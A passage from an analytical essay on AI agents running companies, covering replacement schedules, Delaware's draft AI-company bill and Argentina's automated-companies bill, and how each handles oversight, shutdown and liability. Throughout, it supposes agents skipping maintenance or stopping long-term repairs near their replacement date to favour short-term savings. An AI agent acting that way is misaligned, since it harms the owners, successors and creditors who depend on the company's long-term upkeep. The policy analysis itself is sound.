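Four copies of one model would all leave on the day the developer retired it, so a company that wanted to stagger the departures would need different model versions or suppliers. It would also have to pay for several agents where one might do, and each agent can assume that another is responsible for a job. The expense may be worthwhile even if the agents don't respond to Crémer's incentives, because a newcomer can ask a colleague who has been there for a year about anything missing from the notes.

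### Replacement dates that nobody knows

A company could also choose the replacement date at random. An agent with a 2% chance of being replaced each week can expect about 50 more weeks, however long it has already stayed. If a repair takes 10 hours and saves one hour a week, an agent that counts only its own savings would stop making such repairs after week 40 of a fixed 50-week term. With a random replacement date, it would never have that reason to stop.

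The random date wouldn't rescue the order records, though, because the agent still wouldn't count what its successor will gain.

Keeping a date secret is also difficult when developers publish their retirement schedules. An agent that could leave on any Friday can't save its handover for the last week, so it has to keep the page up to date every week. That is a good habit anyway, but it takes time. Customers and suppliers may also reasonably want to know when the agent they deal with will change.

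### Delaware's AI-run companies

Delaware is the legal home of many large US companies. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to design a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state lifts some of its usual rules, for AI agents in company management. A June 2026 draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create a new kind of firm called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. The bill had not become law by early November, according to *No Human at the Helm* (Kelley, 2026).

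Each AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one owner. During the trial, the owner would have to be an organisation formed in Delaware, and the AIC could test its new service only on other organisations, not individual consumers.

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Fortune, 2026), Norm Ai founder Nay and Delaware Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez argue for the proposal. They say a legal form makes an agent's conduct visible and creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

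That target would mainly be the AIC itself, which would owe its own debts. The owner would have to fund it adequately at the start and add money whenever its funds fell short, and creditors could enforce this. In return, the owner generally wouldn't be liable for anything more, except in cases of fraud, willful violations of law, or business the owner allowed when it knew, or should have known, that this was outside the company's stated purpose.

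The owner would also owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care. The draft states no such duties for the agent, but it presumes that the agent intended any consequence an "ordinarily prudent individual" could reasonably foresee. An AIC therefore probably couldn't excuse a burst pipe by showing that its agent never thought beyond the current quarter.

The owner appoints the agent and can change its structure, abilities and training. If the company has no agent, the owner must run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. The draft doesn't specify how to dismiss an agent that is still working, although the owner can dissolve the company at any time. The state can also suspend a trial and order the company dissolved, and applicants must swear they can shut their agent down.

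Continuity gets less protection. An AIC could in principle last forever, but it would have to dissolve if its owner went bankrupt and nobody replaced the owner, even if the AIC itself were healthy. Each trial must finish within 24 months. Applicants must plan for commitments that outlast the trial, and must either keep fulfilling any ongoing duties afterwards or find someone else to do so. They must also keep records for at least two years after the trial. The agent must record every action in a signed log, which would help a successor find out what happened, though perhaps not why.

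The funding rule could miss neglected maintenance. Suppose the state sets the minimum capital at $100,000, and an AIC has $300,000 in debts and $600,000 in assets, including $150,000 in cash. The company must keep cash equal to the minimum, so the owner can withdraw $50,000. If the agent saves $40,000 by skipping upkeep, the owner can withdraw $90,000, unless someone shows that the company no longer has enough capital for its business.

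| Protection | Nearest rule in the Delaware draft | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance budget | Withdrawals can't leave the company underfunded | Nothing sets money aside for upkeep |
| Reserved decisions | The owner sets the company's purpose | Long loans and asset sales can stay with the agent |
| Independent inspection | The state can audit records on request | Nobody has to inspect the condition of assets |
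| Overlapping terms | The owner fills in between agents | The old and new agents need never meet |
| Unknown end date | The company must tell its business partners the expected end date | The trial's end is known from the start |

Most of these gaps would be easy to fill. For example, a rule could require a maintenance reserve or a week in which both agents work together. The trial's length is a harder problem, because 24 months is too short to show whether AI-run companies neglect investments that pay off in year five.

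Supervision would also depend heavily on one office. The Secretary of State, one of the proposal's main advocates, would chair the committee that admits companies, set the minimum capital, and administer the programme or choose someone else to do it. The committee would have ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, which provides some balance. But companies couldn't appeal its decisions, and because their records wouldn't be public, outsiders would find it hard to judge how well the supervision worked.

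### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government began with a more permissive plan, a bill to overhaul the country's companies law that it sent to Congress on 29 May 2026. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, explains that the bill would let companies operate entirely through algorithms or AI agents, without employees, if they put "Automated" in their names. According to Convergencia Latina, Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, said that nobody knew whether such companies would work but that the idea was worth trying.

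Accountability quickly became the main dispute. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the most delicate legal question is how to assign intention, responsibility and proof when a business has no human operators. Critics raised the issues of responsibility and state oversight when Sturzenegger defended the bill in the Senate in June (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

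Twelve speakers addressed a second hearing in August. The Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento* reports that Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, objected that the bill served only to limit business owners' liability. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, warned that founders were leaving because the laws of places like Delaware suited them better. Governments that compete for companies may be reluctant to require costly inspections or reserves, even if they intend to take the long view.

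On 19 August the government backed down and agreed that AI-run companies would have to name a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also described automated companies as the main subject of the changes. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also combines automated companies with human responsibility.

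Naming a responsible person doesn't settle who is to blame for slow damage. If an agent skips a repair in 2027 and the pipe bursts in 2031, the company may have had three responsible people in between. Blaming whoever holds the post in 2031 would give newcomers a reason to inspect the company before taking the job, but the person from 2027 would escape blame. Blaming the earlier person would discourage neglect more directly, but a court would have to work out when the neglect began. Delaware's draft partly addresses this by making anyone who buys an AIC liable for the previous owner's obligations.

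The original Argentine bill gave shareholders wide freedom to write their own operating rules, so each company's bylaws would probably largely determine how an agent is chosen and replaced, and how any handover works. Marval adds that registries and enforcement authorities couldn't issue resolutions restricting what the law allows. If that provision survives, regulators may struggle to require inspections or overlapping terms later without asking Congress to change the law.

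The bill would also let companies with human directors use AI in their administration. Petra Cremaschi points out in *La Inteligencia Artificial aplicada al órgano de administración de sociedades* that this raises questions about the directors' duty of care. A director might approve an agent's ten-year maintenance plan without understanding it. The law could then hold the director responsible, but only the agent would have thought about year ten.
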